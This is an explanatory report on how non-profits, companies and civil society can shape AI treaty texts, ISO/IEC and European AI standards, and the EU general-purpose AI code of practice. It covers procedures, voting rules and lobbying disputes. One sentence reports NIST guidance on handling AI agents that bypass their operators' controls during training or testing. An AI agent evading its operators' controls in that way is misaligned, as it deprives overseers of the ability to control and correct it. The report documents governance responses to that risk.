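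### Complete AI treaties by non-profits

Several non-profits drafted AI treaties before any negotiations began. An early example, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposes a worldwide limit on the computing power that developers may use to train a model. The most detailed draft is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks, to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods.

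*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a plan for an agreement, with a full treaty text and commentary. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join later. Its fifteen articles would ban the development of superintelligence and restrict the training, chips and research that could lead to it.

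The limits on training are measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. A new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and one between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Further training of an existing model would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the proposed maximum.

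The agreement would require states to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would decide unanimously. A technical body would inspect facilities and update the limits, and its director could change important thresholds for up to 30 days in an emergency. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement would also allow narrowly targeted cyber or military action against a project to build superintelligence if other methods failed.

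*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes much of its structure from arms control treaties. Its opening ban follows the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its short-notice inspections follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, so government lawyers would recognise many of its provisions. The paper describes the treaty as an illustration, and its writers admit that they are "not well-versed in international law".

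States are free to decide whether to negotiate a treaty and which text to start from, so none has to consider an outside draft. No government or international body asked MIRI for a draft. The full report runs to more than fifty pages, and even the UN's highest consultative status would let an organisation circulate only a short extract, which delegates could ignore. ILO members, by contrast, must bring each convention before their national authorities.

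Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, but they want a text ready if that changes, for example after a serious accident. The history of the Geneva Conventions gives this idea some support, because the ICRC had a draft on civilians in 1934 and governments adopted a convention in 1949. But governments had asked the ICRC to do the work, and the ICRC could present it at a regular conference.

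MIRI proposes that the United States and China proceed in stages. They would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, then notify each other of major training runs, and later test ways to verify limits on training. Each stage would give officials a reason to use part of the draft. Scher and colleagues concede that progress in training methods could make the agreement less effective, so the draft might need substantial revision if adoption takes many years.

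A government looking for a ready-made treaty would also have to choose between incompatible ones. MIRI wants to stop the development of superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* contains draft treaty text for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across mental tasks. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which states jointly ran communications satellites. A drafter that enough governments trust could combine or reject such texts before negotiations, as the ICRC did with the Danish and Greek drafts, but no non-profit has that position in AI.

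Some campaigners are looking for sponsors inside legislatures. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti, who leads the non-profit ControlAI, reports that ControlAI has shared a draft bill to ban superintelligence with congressional offices of both parties. He also describes a British bill that Alex Sobel, a member of Parliament, introduced on 8 September 2026. It would require the United Kingdom to champion an international ban. If Parliament passed it, the government would have a duty to seek a treaty, though not necessarily one that used the campaigners' wording.

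### What carries over to frontier AI

Each of the older routes depended on conditions that may be missing in AI.

| Route | What helped it work | Position in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted drafter | Governments requested work from the ICRC and reviewed its drafts early | No non-state organisation has a comparable mandate |
| Commercial drafter | Treaties gave companies rights and promised states economic gains | Safety rules would mainly give developers duties |
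| Drafting seats | Disability organisations could speak for the people whose rights were at stake | It is less clear who can speak for everyone whom AI may affect |
| Right to submit papers | The IMO has regular meetings, an agenda and power to adopt rules | No global body has this role for frontier AI |
| Votes | Most countries have organised employers and workers | Most countries have no frontier developer |
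| Friendly states | Each state could give up its own landmines | A few countries host nearly all frontier developers |

The ILO's formula is the hardest to copy. Only a few countries have frontier developers, so a developer delegate from each of 187 countries would make little sense, and those few companies would probably end up speaking for the rest. Workers also have a direct interest in opposing employers on many questions, while outside evaluators often have developers as customers and so do not oppose them in the same way.

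The landmine route has a different weakness. A ban among willing states reduced the number of mines even though major military powers stayed out, but an AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the companies it was meant to regulate. Its members could still set conditions for selling models in their markets, but they would have less control over models that a developer used only internally or sold elsewhere.

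Some procedures would transfer more easily because they don't depend on how many countries have a frontier developer. Governments could ask a group with outside members to prepare a draft, as they did for the disability convention, without giving those members a vote on the final text. They could also show a draft to experts well before the formal talks, or require an objecting state to give written reasons. A co-sponsorship rule like the IMO's would let governments control the agenda while outsiders submit wording on subjects already open for discussion. Someone would still have to choose which organisations to admit.

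Businesses might draft AI treaty text where a treaty would save developers money. For example, if several countries one day required separate tests of the same model, developers could want a treaty under which each country accepts a proper evaluation from another, much as courts accept foreign arbitration awards under the New York Convention.

### The sample clause on each route

A trusted drafter like the ICRC would test the sample clause on governments first. If a major AI power objected to the fixed period of 20 working days, the drafter might remove the period before the conference to save the rest.

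In a mixed drafting group, a safety organisation could introduce the clause itself and explain why evaluators need 20 days. Any developer in the group could challenge it immediately. The group might agree on outside evaluation and leave the 20-day period in a footnote for governments to settle.

At a body like the IMO, an evaluators' association could submit the clause as a paper if testing before release was already on the agenda. If not, the association would first need a state to co-sponsor the new subject. Under ILO-style voting, the clause would need a two-thirds majority, and developers could try to defeat it by abstaining together. Developers would have a strong incentive to negotiate a shorter period in committee instead, where they could vote on every amendment.

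The clause would not fit MIRI's draft, under which a technical body, rather than a private evaluator, would test new models to update the limits on training. The results would be secret by default, although the body could share summaries. A safety organisation that wanted independent evaluators would have to persuade MIRI or a sponsoring government to rewrite the article on testing.

The clause might have its best chance in a treaty on mutual recognition, because developers would give up some control over their timetables but avoid repeating the evaluation in every country. Countries could agree to accept a foreign evaluation only if the evaluator had received the access that the clause requires. Governments might still make the 20-day period optional, as they did with the insolvency rule for aircraft. A developer could then have the evaluation done in a country with a shorter period, unless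 other countries could refuse to recognise it.

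## Submitting text to technical standards bodies

Company employees, academics and other outside experts write most technical standards. They don't need a government to adopt their wording first, as they would in most treaty negotiations. However, national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and BSI in the United Kingdom, usually hold the votes, so an outside expert has to work through one of them or through a recognised association.

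The two main organisations for worldwide standards on AI are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). They run a joint committee on information technology, and its subcommittee SC 42 has handled AI since 2017. The subcommittee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), covers how an organisation should manage the AI it develops or uses.

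### Who can propose an international standard

Under the joint rules of procedure, the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), those who may propose a new standard in a committee's field include national bodies, the committee's secretariat, other committees, the technical management board that supervises the committees, the chief executive, and outside organisations with Category A liaison.

Category A liaison status is for organisations that contribute to the work of a whole committee. The applicant must be a non-profit legal entity with relevant expertise. It must also have members, be open to new ones worldwide or across a broad region, and have a procedure for consulting stakeholders and agreeing on a position. If the national body in its home country objects, the technical management board decides the matter. The application also needs approval from two-thirds of the voting full members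 (P-members), which are the national bodies that have agreed to take an active part in the committee.

An organisation with Category A liaison cannot vote, but it can propose a standard, comment on drafts and send experts to the working groups that write the text. Its experts can also lead a project. Category C liaison is easier to obtain, but it covers only one working group, and the organisation cannot vote, propose projects or lead them.

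A developer cannot obtain liaison status because it is a business, but its trade association can, and national bodies can appoint the developer's employees to working groups. A professional association of evaluators could qualify for Category A. A safety organisation with staff and donors but no members would probably not qualify, and its best option would be to join its national standards body.

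An organisation that has already written a full specification may be able to shorten the process. If ISO and IEC approve it as a "recognized submitter", it can put the finished text forward for adoption. OASIS, an industry consortium, used an earlier version of this procedure for its OpenDocument file format, which became an international standard in 2006.

### From proposal to publication

A standard normally passes through six stages.

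| Stage | What happens | Time allowed | How the stage ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The proposer explains the need for a standard and provides a first draft or an outline | 12-week ballot, or 8 weeks if the chair shortens it | Two-thirds of the full members voting approve, and at least five of them supply experts (four in small committees) |
| Preparation | A working group writes the working draft | No fixed period | The group reaches consensus |
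| Committee | National bodies and liaison organisations comment on the committee draft | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft | The chair finds consensus among the full members |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and may comment | 12 weeks | The draft passes the two tests described below |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text, without technical changes | 6 weeks | The text passes the same two tests |
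| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes the standard | 6 weeks | The standard is available |

The shortest periods in the table add up to 40 weeks (8 + 8 + 12 + 6 + 6), not counting time spent writing and revising the text. Committees can sometimes skip the committee or approval stage. The central office cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, unless the committee gets an extension of up to a year.

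The proposer has considerable influence at the start because it must make every effort to supply a first working draft and it nominates the project leader. If the committee accepts the nominee and does not appoint a separate editor, the project leader also edits the text. An organisation with Category A liaison can therefore have its own expert edit the standard, although that expert must follow the working group's instructions and act neutrally.

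Everyone else influences the text mainly through comments. The usual comment form has a column for the commenter's proposed wording and another for the committee's response. The Directives require committees to respond to all comments, whereas nobody has to answer the written statements that the UN circulates for non-governmental organisations. Comments from liaison organisations should get the same treatment as those from national bodies. After the enquiry vote, the secretariat sends national bodies a report with every comment and the secretariat's observation on each. The Directives do not specify how detailed an observation must be, so a committee can reject a long comment in a few words.

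An organisation that finds a problem in the final draft is too late to change the wording, because the secretariat keeps comments on that draft for the next revision of the standard.

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues by an important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity. The committee's leadership judges whether the opposition is important enough to count. The leadership must then try to resolve the disagreement, but it can go ahead if it fails, and opponents may appeal.

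### A worked ballot

A draft passes the enquiry stage only if at least two-thirds of full members' votes are in favour and no more than one-quarter of all votes are negative. The second count includes votes from national bodies that are not full members of the committee. Neither count includes abstentions.

In this invented ballot, 30 full members and six other national bodies vote on a draft:

| Voters | In favour | Against | Total |
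|---|---|---|---|
| Full members | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Other national bodies | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| All | 26 | 10 | 36 |

The draft passes the first test, because 21 ÷ 30 = 70%. It fails the second, because 10 ÷ 36 = 27.8%, so the committee cannot move it forward.

The supporters need to switch only one opponent's vote to yes, since nine negative votes out of 36 are exactly one-quarter. If one opponent abstained instead, that would not be enough, because nine out of 35 is 25.7%. Two opponents abstaining would be enough, leaving eight negative votes out of 34, or 23.5%.

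A vote against a draft counts only if it comes with technical comments. This helps organisations that have no vote but can write a good technical objection for a national body to use. If the draft fails the vote, the committee can revise it and hold another vote, return it to the committee stage, turn it into a less formal document called a Technical Specification, or cancel the project.

### The European committee

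European standards on AI come from JTC 21, a joint committee of two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. The Danish standards body runs the committee's secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the two organisations for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. These are meant to become harmonised standards for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as AI used in hiring or in critical infrastructure.

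An expert normally joins a national standards body, pays its membership fee and asks to join the national delegation. Working groups write the text, and the experts in them represent themselves or their employers rather than their countries. National bodies then vote on the finished drafts, with more weight given to those from more populous countries. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone from a CEN and CENELEC member country who has an interest in a draft can comment on it during the public enquiry, even without belonging to a standards body.

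EU Regulation 1025/2012 also requires European standards bodies to encourage and facilitate participation by four groups that larger businesses could easily outnumber: small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and social interests such as workers. Annex III sets the conditions under which a European organisation representing each group can receive EU funding. The current organisations are Small Business Standards, the consumer body ANEC, the environmental group ECOS and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC).

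The Annex III organisations can attend JTC 21 meetings, propose wording and give opinions on drafts, but they cannot vote. An AI safety organisation concerned about accidents with very capable models does not clearly belong to any of the four groups. It could try to persuade ANEC or ETUC to submit its wording, but both organisations already have their own priorities in JTC 21.

### Why the courts treat these standards as law

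Two judgments by the EU's Court of Justice explain why it matters who writes a harmonised standard.

In the first case, the contractor James Elliott Construction sued its supplier of crushed stone after cracks appeared in a Dublin building. The parties disagreed about whether the stone met a standard based on a European harmonised standard, and Irish judges asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the European one. In 2016 the Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard is part of EU law. A private organisation writes the text, but the Commission requests it, supervises the process and publishes the reference that gives the standard its legal effect.

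In the second case, the Commission had refused to give two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, free copies of four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. It wanted to protect the copyright of the standards bodies, which normally sell these documents. In 2024 the Court annulled the refusal, ruling that the public interest in knowing the law was more important.

These judgments strengthen the public's claim to see finished harmonised standards, but they do not give access to meetings or drafts. They also show that after a vote in JTC 21, a standard gains the legal effect only if the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The Commission can refuse if the text does not properly cover the Act's requirements.

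### Delays and the fast track

The Commission originally wanted the AI Act standards by April 2025, but the committee missed the deadline. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, so companies risked having to comply before they could see the standards. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) estimated that companies would need at least 12 months to implement the standards. Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems and sits on the board of a German industry association, so he has an interest in the outcome, but it is plausible that compliance would take about a year.

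In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. Standards that passed the enquiry vote could be published without the usual second vote. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the most delayed drafts and return them to the working groups. The two bodies aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

ISO and IEC also skip the second vote when the enquiry leads to no technical changes. The small drafting group is easier to object to, because large companies are more likely to have experts who are "already active" than a consumer group that can afford to send someone only occasionally. The working groups can still change the text when it comes back, but by then they have less time and a complete draft in front of them. The Council of Europe's AI negotiators gave observers a similar role when they moved the drafting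 into a closed group.

A new timetable added to the pressure. ETUC reported in December 2025 that each period for resolving comments would have a strict time limit. A deadline can stop one participant from holding up the work, but it can also lead a committee to reject a difficult comment that it might have accepted after more discussion.

The quality management standard was the first of the requested standards to reach public enquiry, in late October 2025. In mid-2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as *Regulating AI Agents* notes. The delay gave the committee more time and weakened the case for shortcuts.

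The sample clause belongs under the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which the Commission's 2023 request does not cover. The code of practice covers these duties for now, but the Act provides for harmonised standards to replace it once they exist, so a new Commission request could move the subject to JTC 21.

### Who sits on the European committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members, and their code of conduct tells participants not to reveal who else took part in a meeting. The campaign group behind Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) therefore searched online, particularly on LinkedIn, for people who described themselves as involved in JTC 21. It found 143:

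| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The widely reported figure of 55% includes both companies and consultancies. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but the largest groups came from a few multinationals. The search found four current employees from each of Microsoft, IBM and Huawei.

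The count covers less than half of the committee. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the membership as more than 300 experts. If there are 300 and none of those the search missed worked for a company or consultancy, people from companies and consultancies would make up 78 ÷ 300 = 26% of the committee. If all of those it missed did, the share would be (78 + 157) ÷ 300 = 78%. Consultants may also be more likely than academics or trade unionists to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn.

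The count alone therefore does not prove that business has a majority, but the European Commission acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still provides most participants, which it considers normal for highly technical work. It added that civil society clearly has more experts in this committee than in those for other safety laws. The JTC 21 secretariat did not respond when Corporate Europe Observatory asked for a list of participants. Members can see the list on an internal platform, and outsiders can apply to join through a national body.

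A headcount also does not show how companies use their seats. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who supported the same position and turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also saw experts in different delegations defend comments from the same company. Consultants do not have to say publicly which client they represent.

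The group also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the European Commission's role with the letter *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, and the Commission has replied. The Ombudsman can recommend changes but cannot order the Commission to make them, and has no authority over CEN and CENELEC.

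### Drafts prepared before formal work begins

According to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for many years, drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. Companies can submit their internal policies, which then shape the text, and organisations without a ready-made policy have to react to what the companies submitted.

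In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a pilot project for "zero drafts" to give more people a say in the first text of AI standards. NIST picks a subject, collects ideas from anyone who wants to contribute, publishes an outline or draft for comment, and offers the result to a standards body as a starting point. The first subjects included testing AI systems and documenting models and data.

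Contributors to a zero draft do not need to join a national body or pay a fee, but they have little control, because NIST decides what goes into the draft and the standards body can rewrite or ignore it. Still, if a committee accepts the draft, it starts with wording that a small non-profit may have influenced.

NIST also writes guidance that could later serve as material for a standard. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that bypass their operators' controls during training or testing. Members of a task group in NIST's AI consortium gave feedback on the text, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the recommended preparations include using independent external auditors. This recommendation overlaps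 with the sample clause, although the clause covers testing a model before release and the guidance covers preparing for incidents during development.

The UK's AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* on 12 October 2026, after the Prime Minister promised in September to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. The institute argues that AI has outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks, and that some risks now emerge during development, before a model reaches the public. It wants to work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and says it is not trying to impose requirements.

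When companies try a method voluntarily, experts on a standards committee can see whether it works before they make it a requirement. But those companies also gain a strong influence on what counts as normal. If every developer gives evaluators one week, a later committee may treat one week as best practice, even if evaluators need four.

### What it costs to take part

The evidence that participation is expensive is better than the evidence on the exact amounts. ISO/IEC list travel and experts' working time among the costs of making a standard, along with the fees national bodies pay to support the central offices. Experts may also have to pay to join a national body. The Directives ask committees to offer remote participation where possible, which reduces travel but not the hours needed to read drafts and write comments.

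An expert who spends one day a week on a single standard for three years, with six weeks off each year, works on it for 46 × 3 = 138 days, well over half of a full-time working year. JTC 21 has several dozen projects. A large company can assign different employees to different drafts, while a small non-profit has to choose one or two. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, acknowledged that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profits, even when the non-profits do everything they can.

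Kilian and colleagues also found that participation and influence in the standards committees were unequal, and they were concerned about start-ups too. Small developers and large safety organisations may therefore have more in common on this issue than their positions on regulation suggest.

A lack of technical knowledge can be another obstacle. For *Beyond Code* (2024), Ki, Long and colleagues interviewed six people from civil society organisations that had worked on the AI Act or the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Money, logistics and the technical language of the discussions had made it harder to take part. This was a small student project about legislation and treaty talks, but standards meetings are usually more technical than either.

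Public money covers part of the cost for some participants. The EU helps fund the Annex III organisations, and its StandICT.eu project has given grants to individual European experts for work on digital standards, including AI. Neither scheme was designed for AI safety organisations. A grant may pay for a specialist's time on one draft, but an organisation needs staff who can follow the subject for years and notice when someone removes an important word.

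### The sample clause in a standards committee

An evaluators' association with Category A liaison could propose an international standard on testing AI models before release. It would include the sample clause in the first draft and nominate its own expert as project leader. Two-thirds of the SC 42 full members that vote would have to support the project, and at least five would have to supply experts. The association would therefore need to speak to national bodies several months before the ballot.

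The working group would first ask for definitions of "qualified", "new model" and "access", which would probably improve the clause. The 20-day period would be harder to defend, because developers' experts could argue that the right period depends on the model and the risk. The association would need data from earlier evaluations to show what testers miss when they have less time.

In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" introduces a requirement and "should" introduces a recommendation. A committee could therefore make the 20 days optional by changing one word of the clause, so that a developer "should" rather than "shall" give access. If the experts agreed that the subject was too new for a full standard, they could publish a Technical Specification, which can still contain requirements.

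In Europe, the association would first need the Commission to request a standard on general-purpose models. JTC 21 could then adopt the clause with the word "shall", and the Commission could cite the standard in the Official Journal. A developer could still give evaluators only ten days, but it would lose the presumption of compliance with the relevant duty and have to convince the AI Office that ten days were enough.

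## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Until harmonised standards for general-purpose models exist, developers can rely on the code of practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025. About 1,000 people could comment, and the companies the code would regulate also met the drafters separately. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, chose most of these arrangements because the AI Act did not specify them.

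### What Article 56 provides

Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the drafting of codes. The Office "may invite" developers, which the Act calls providers, and national authorities to participate. Civil society organisations, industry, academia and other stakeholders, including independent experts, "may support the process".

The wording gives developers a more central role, but even they have no right to take part. The Act's explanatory preamble also makes consultation optional. In Recital 116, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Office "could, where appropriate" consult civil society and other experts.

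Article 56 also gives outsiders a weaker protection. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, must aim to ensure that a code takes due account of the needs of all interested parties, including people affected by AI. A safety organisation could cite this duty in a complaint, but the duty concerns the code's content and gives the organisation no right to submit wording.

The Act required a code by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself, so developers could not avoid their duties under the Act by blocking the code.

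### Applicants, working groups and chairs

The AI Office opened its call for participants on 30 July 2024, and the European Commission admitted only eligible applicants who met the August deadline. More than 1,000 stakeholders applied and the Office approved nearly 400 organisations, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl. Drafting began on 30 September with an online plenary of nearly 1,000 people.

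The plenary had four working groups:

1. transparency and copyright
2. identifying and assessing systemic risks, which are the large-scale risks of the most capable models
3. technical measures to reduce those risks
4. developers' internal risk management and governance.

The 13 chairs and vice-chairs who led these groups also wrote the drafts. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The AI Office selected them from experts who had expressed an interest. Its criteria were expertise, experience and independence, "including absence of financial interests", along with gender and geographic diversity, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

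The financial criterion kept developers' employees and shareholders from writing the text. It would not necessarily exclude an expert whose research depended on a donor with strong views about AI. Participants could not elect or veto the chairs.

### Three drafts and their comment rounds

The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. Each draft led to a round of working group meetings, workshops with developers and discussions with member states. According to the European Commission's March 2025 account, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, participants could comment in the meetings or in writing within two weeks. The actual periods varied, and participants had 19 days, until 30 March, to comment on the third draft.

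The consultation before the first draft received 427 submissions, and the survey on the first draft received 354. Thirteen people had to read several hundred responses and publish a second draft about three weeks after the comment period closed. They could hardly have written a reasoned answer to each one, and the Act did not require it.

Most of what participants could do depended on the AI Office's own procedure:

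| Step | Who could take it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the plenary | Applicants that the AI Office approved | The Office's discretion |
| Commenting on drafts | All plenary participants | The Office's procedure; the Act does not mention comments |
| Meeting the chairs in developer workshops | Developers | The Office's invitation, which the Act permits |
| Writing the text | The 13 chairs and vice-chairs | Appointment by the Office |
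| Getting a reasoned answer to a comment | Nobody | No provision |
| Assessing whether the code is adequate | The AI Office and the AI Board | A duty under Article 56, including publication of the assessment |

A national body that comments on an international standard is in a stronger position than a commenter on the EU code, because the standards committee has to respond. But a safety organisation could comment on the code without paying a fee or finding a national delegation to join.

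Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the inclusive process but saw the speed of drafting and the technical knowledge it required as barriers. Others accused the chairs and the AI Office of favouring US technology companies.

### Outside evaluation in the drafts

The duty to use outside evaluators changed its form between the drafts. The first draft left open how much testing was "sufficient".

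By the third draft, independent outside assessment was one of 16 safety and security commitments. Developers had to obtain an assessment before putting a model with systemic risk on the market, unless the model qualified as sufficiently safe. They also had to support exploratory research by outsiders after release.

The final text has ten safety and security commitments. Outside evaluation is no longer a separate commitment but part of the rules on analysing risk, with details in an appendix. Developers must still arrange it, except for similarly safe models or when they could not find an evaluator. They must also give some outside evaluators free access after release, except for similarly safe models.

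The changes made the duty easier to apply but easier to avoid. An evaluator can now point to the criteria and the example period in the appendix. However, a developer can first argue that its new model resembles an older, safe one. If the AI Office accepts such arguments readily, many releases could go ahead without a new outside evaluation.

It is hard to tell who secured or weakened particular wording, because the AI Office did not publish individual comments alongside the drafts. An anonymous representative of an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted external evaluation, but much less strongly than the rules on copyright. External evaluation may have survived partly because developers cared more about copyright.

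Later drafts weakened other provisions more. The second draft treated large-scale, illegal discrimination as a systemic risk that developers had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked in identical wording for this assessment to become optional, and the third draft moved such discrimination to a list of risks for potential consideration. On copyright, a duty to check datasets obtained from others became a duty to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

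The lobbying papers show what the companies wanted, and the successive drafts show that they got some of it. This does not prove that the papers caused the changes, since the US government and business groups were pressing for similar ones. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) attributes the changes to feedback on the second draft in general. Developers were among those giving feedback, so they could still have heavily influenced the changes.

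### Separate workshops for developers

The most serious complaint about the process was that developers had more access to the chairs than other participants did. Developers attended the same plenary and working groups as everyone else, but also had their own workshops with the chairs in each drafting round. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitees.

Other participants had much more restricted contact with the chairs. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took up the ten most popular. Interviewees told Corporate Europe Observatory that participants could not unmute themselves or post comments during the meetings. Some deadlines for requesting a speaking slot fell before the relevant document was available. The European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants but did not get one, so its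 secretary general looked for allies by writing down the names she saw on the screen.

Who said what in the developer workshops was confidential, but the European Commission promised to make high-level minutes available to all plenary participants. Several participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never received any. Civil society groups also asked for their own workshop, but got one only after the third draft. According to Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation ARTICLE 19, the AI Office told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

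A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, rejected the criticism in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. He told Kroet that "no one received any 'structural favouring'" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the process, in which developers had dedicated workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation". The Commission gave a better defence there, that developers would have to apply the code. Drafters do need to know whether a duty is technically feasible, but that would more easily justify holding a technical meeting with minutes than withholding the minutes from everyone else.

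Google made the opposite complaint. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, it objected that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" developers. Google was right about the number of organisations. If 15 US companies were nearly half of the developers in the workshops, a little over 30 of the nearly 400 organisations were developers, or about 8%. But the plenary did not vote, so their majority gave the other organisations no control over the text. Direct conversations with the drafters probably gave organisations more influence than numbers did.

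Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, in which the AI Office included civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave developers direct access in return. Some organisations, including Reporters Without Borders, disagreed strongly enough to leave. Others stayed because they feared the code would be weaker without them, even though their presence made the process look more legitimate.

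Access may have become more unequal towards the end of drafting. After the last round of comments closed in March 2025, the chairs finished the text without publishing another draft. In July, a group of members of the European Parliament complained that they had not seen significant changes to the final draft beforehand, while most developers had "reportedly received the full text". They also alleged that late changes had removed elements of public transparency and weakened risk assessment, according to Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accuse the Commission of giving a few US companies exclusive access. Nemitz is a former Commission official, and Oueslati works at a non-profit active in AI governance. Their article is an opinion piece, and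 the lawmakers' use of "reportedly" suggests they had not seen proof.

Developers also had influence because they could refuse to sign the code. A code without major signatories would have embarrassed the Commission, and Meta announced as early as February 2025 that it would not sign. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that treating signatures as the measure of success allowed companies to weaken the text. Even so, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, called the final version overly prescriptive.

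### The contractors and the complaint to the Ombudsman

The AI Office also hired outside help to run the process. The contract went to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Corporate Europe Observatory found that all three had ties to developers:

- Wavestone helped French companies to adopt Microsoft's Copilot and received a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, while it was working for the AI Office.
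- Intellera had belonged since April 2024 to Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others.
- CEPS had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft as corporate members, which pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year.

According to insiders, the contractors prepared meetings, managed communication with stakeholders, and reviewed or summarised written comments before these reached the drafters. The last task is the most sensitive, because a chair with hundreds of submissions and little time may rely on the summary. The contractors did not draft the code themselves, and the investigation did not show that any of them distorted a summary.

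Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said such ties are not automatically a legal conflict of interest, although they could be politically problematic. EU rules require the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could affect its ability to do the work impartially, so it matters what the companies declared and how the Commission checked it. The two groups said the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

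On 4 June 2025 they complained to the European Ombudsman, arguing that the Commission should not have awarded the contract to consultancies with a commercial interest in the rules (Kroet 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The complaint had a precedent from 2020, when the previous Ombudsman found that the Commission should have been "more vigilant" before it hired the asset manager BlackRock to study banking rules (Agence Europe, *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case*).

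The outcome of the 2025 complaint is unclear. In May 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, described three ongoing inquiries into AI, none of which concerned the contractors (The Brussels Times, *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*). She may have closed the case by then or decided not to open an inquiry. The code had already been in use for months, and a finding against the Commission would not have changed its wording.

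### Assessment, signatures and enforcement

The chairs delivered the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. The Commission and the AI Board confirmed on 1 August that it was an adequate way for developers to show compliance. The next day, the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

The Commission says that in this assessment it can only accept or reject the code as a whole. It gave this answer after a member of the European Parliament complained that the code exempts developers in some circumstances from keeping information on energy use that the Act requires. In February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to explain its position (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). If the Commission is right, it cannot correct individual clauses once the code is finished,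 which makes access to the penholders even more valuable.

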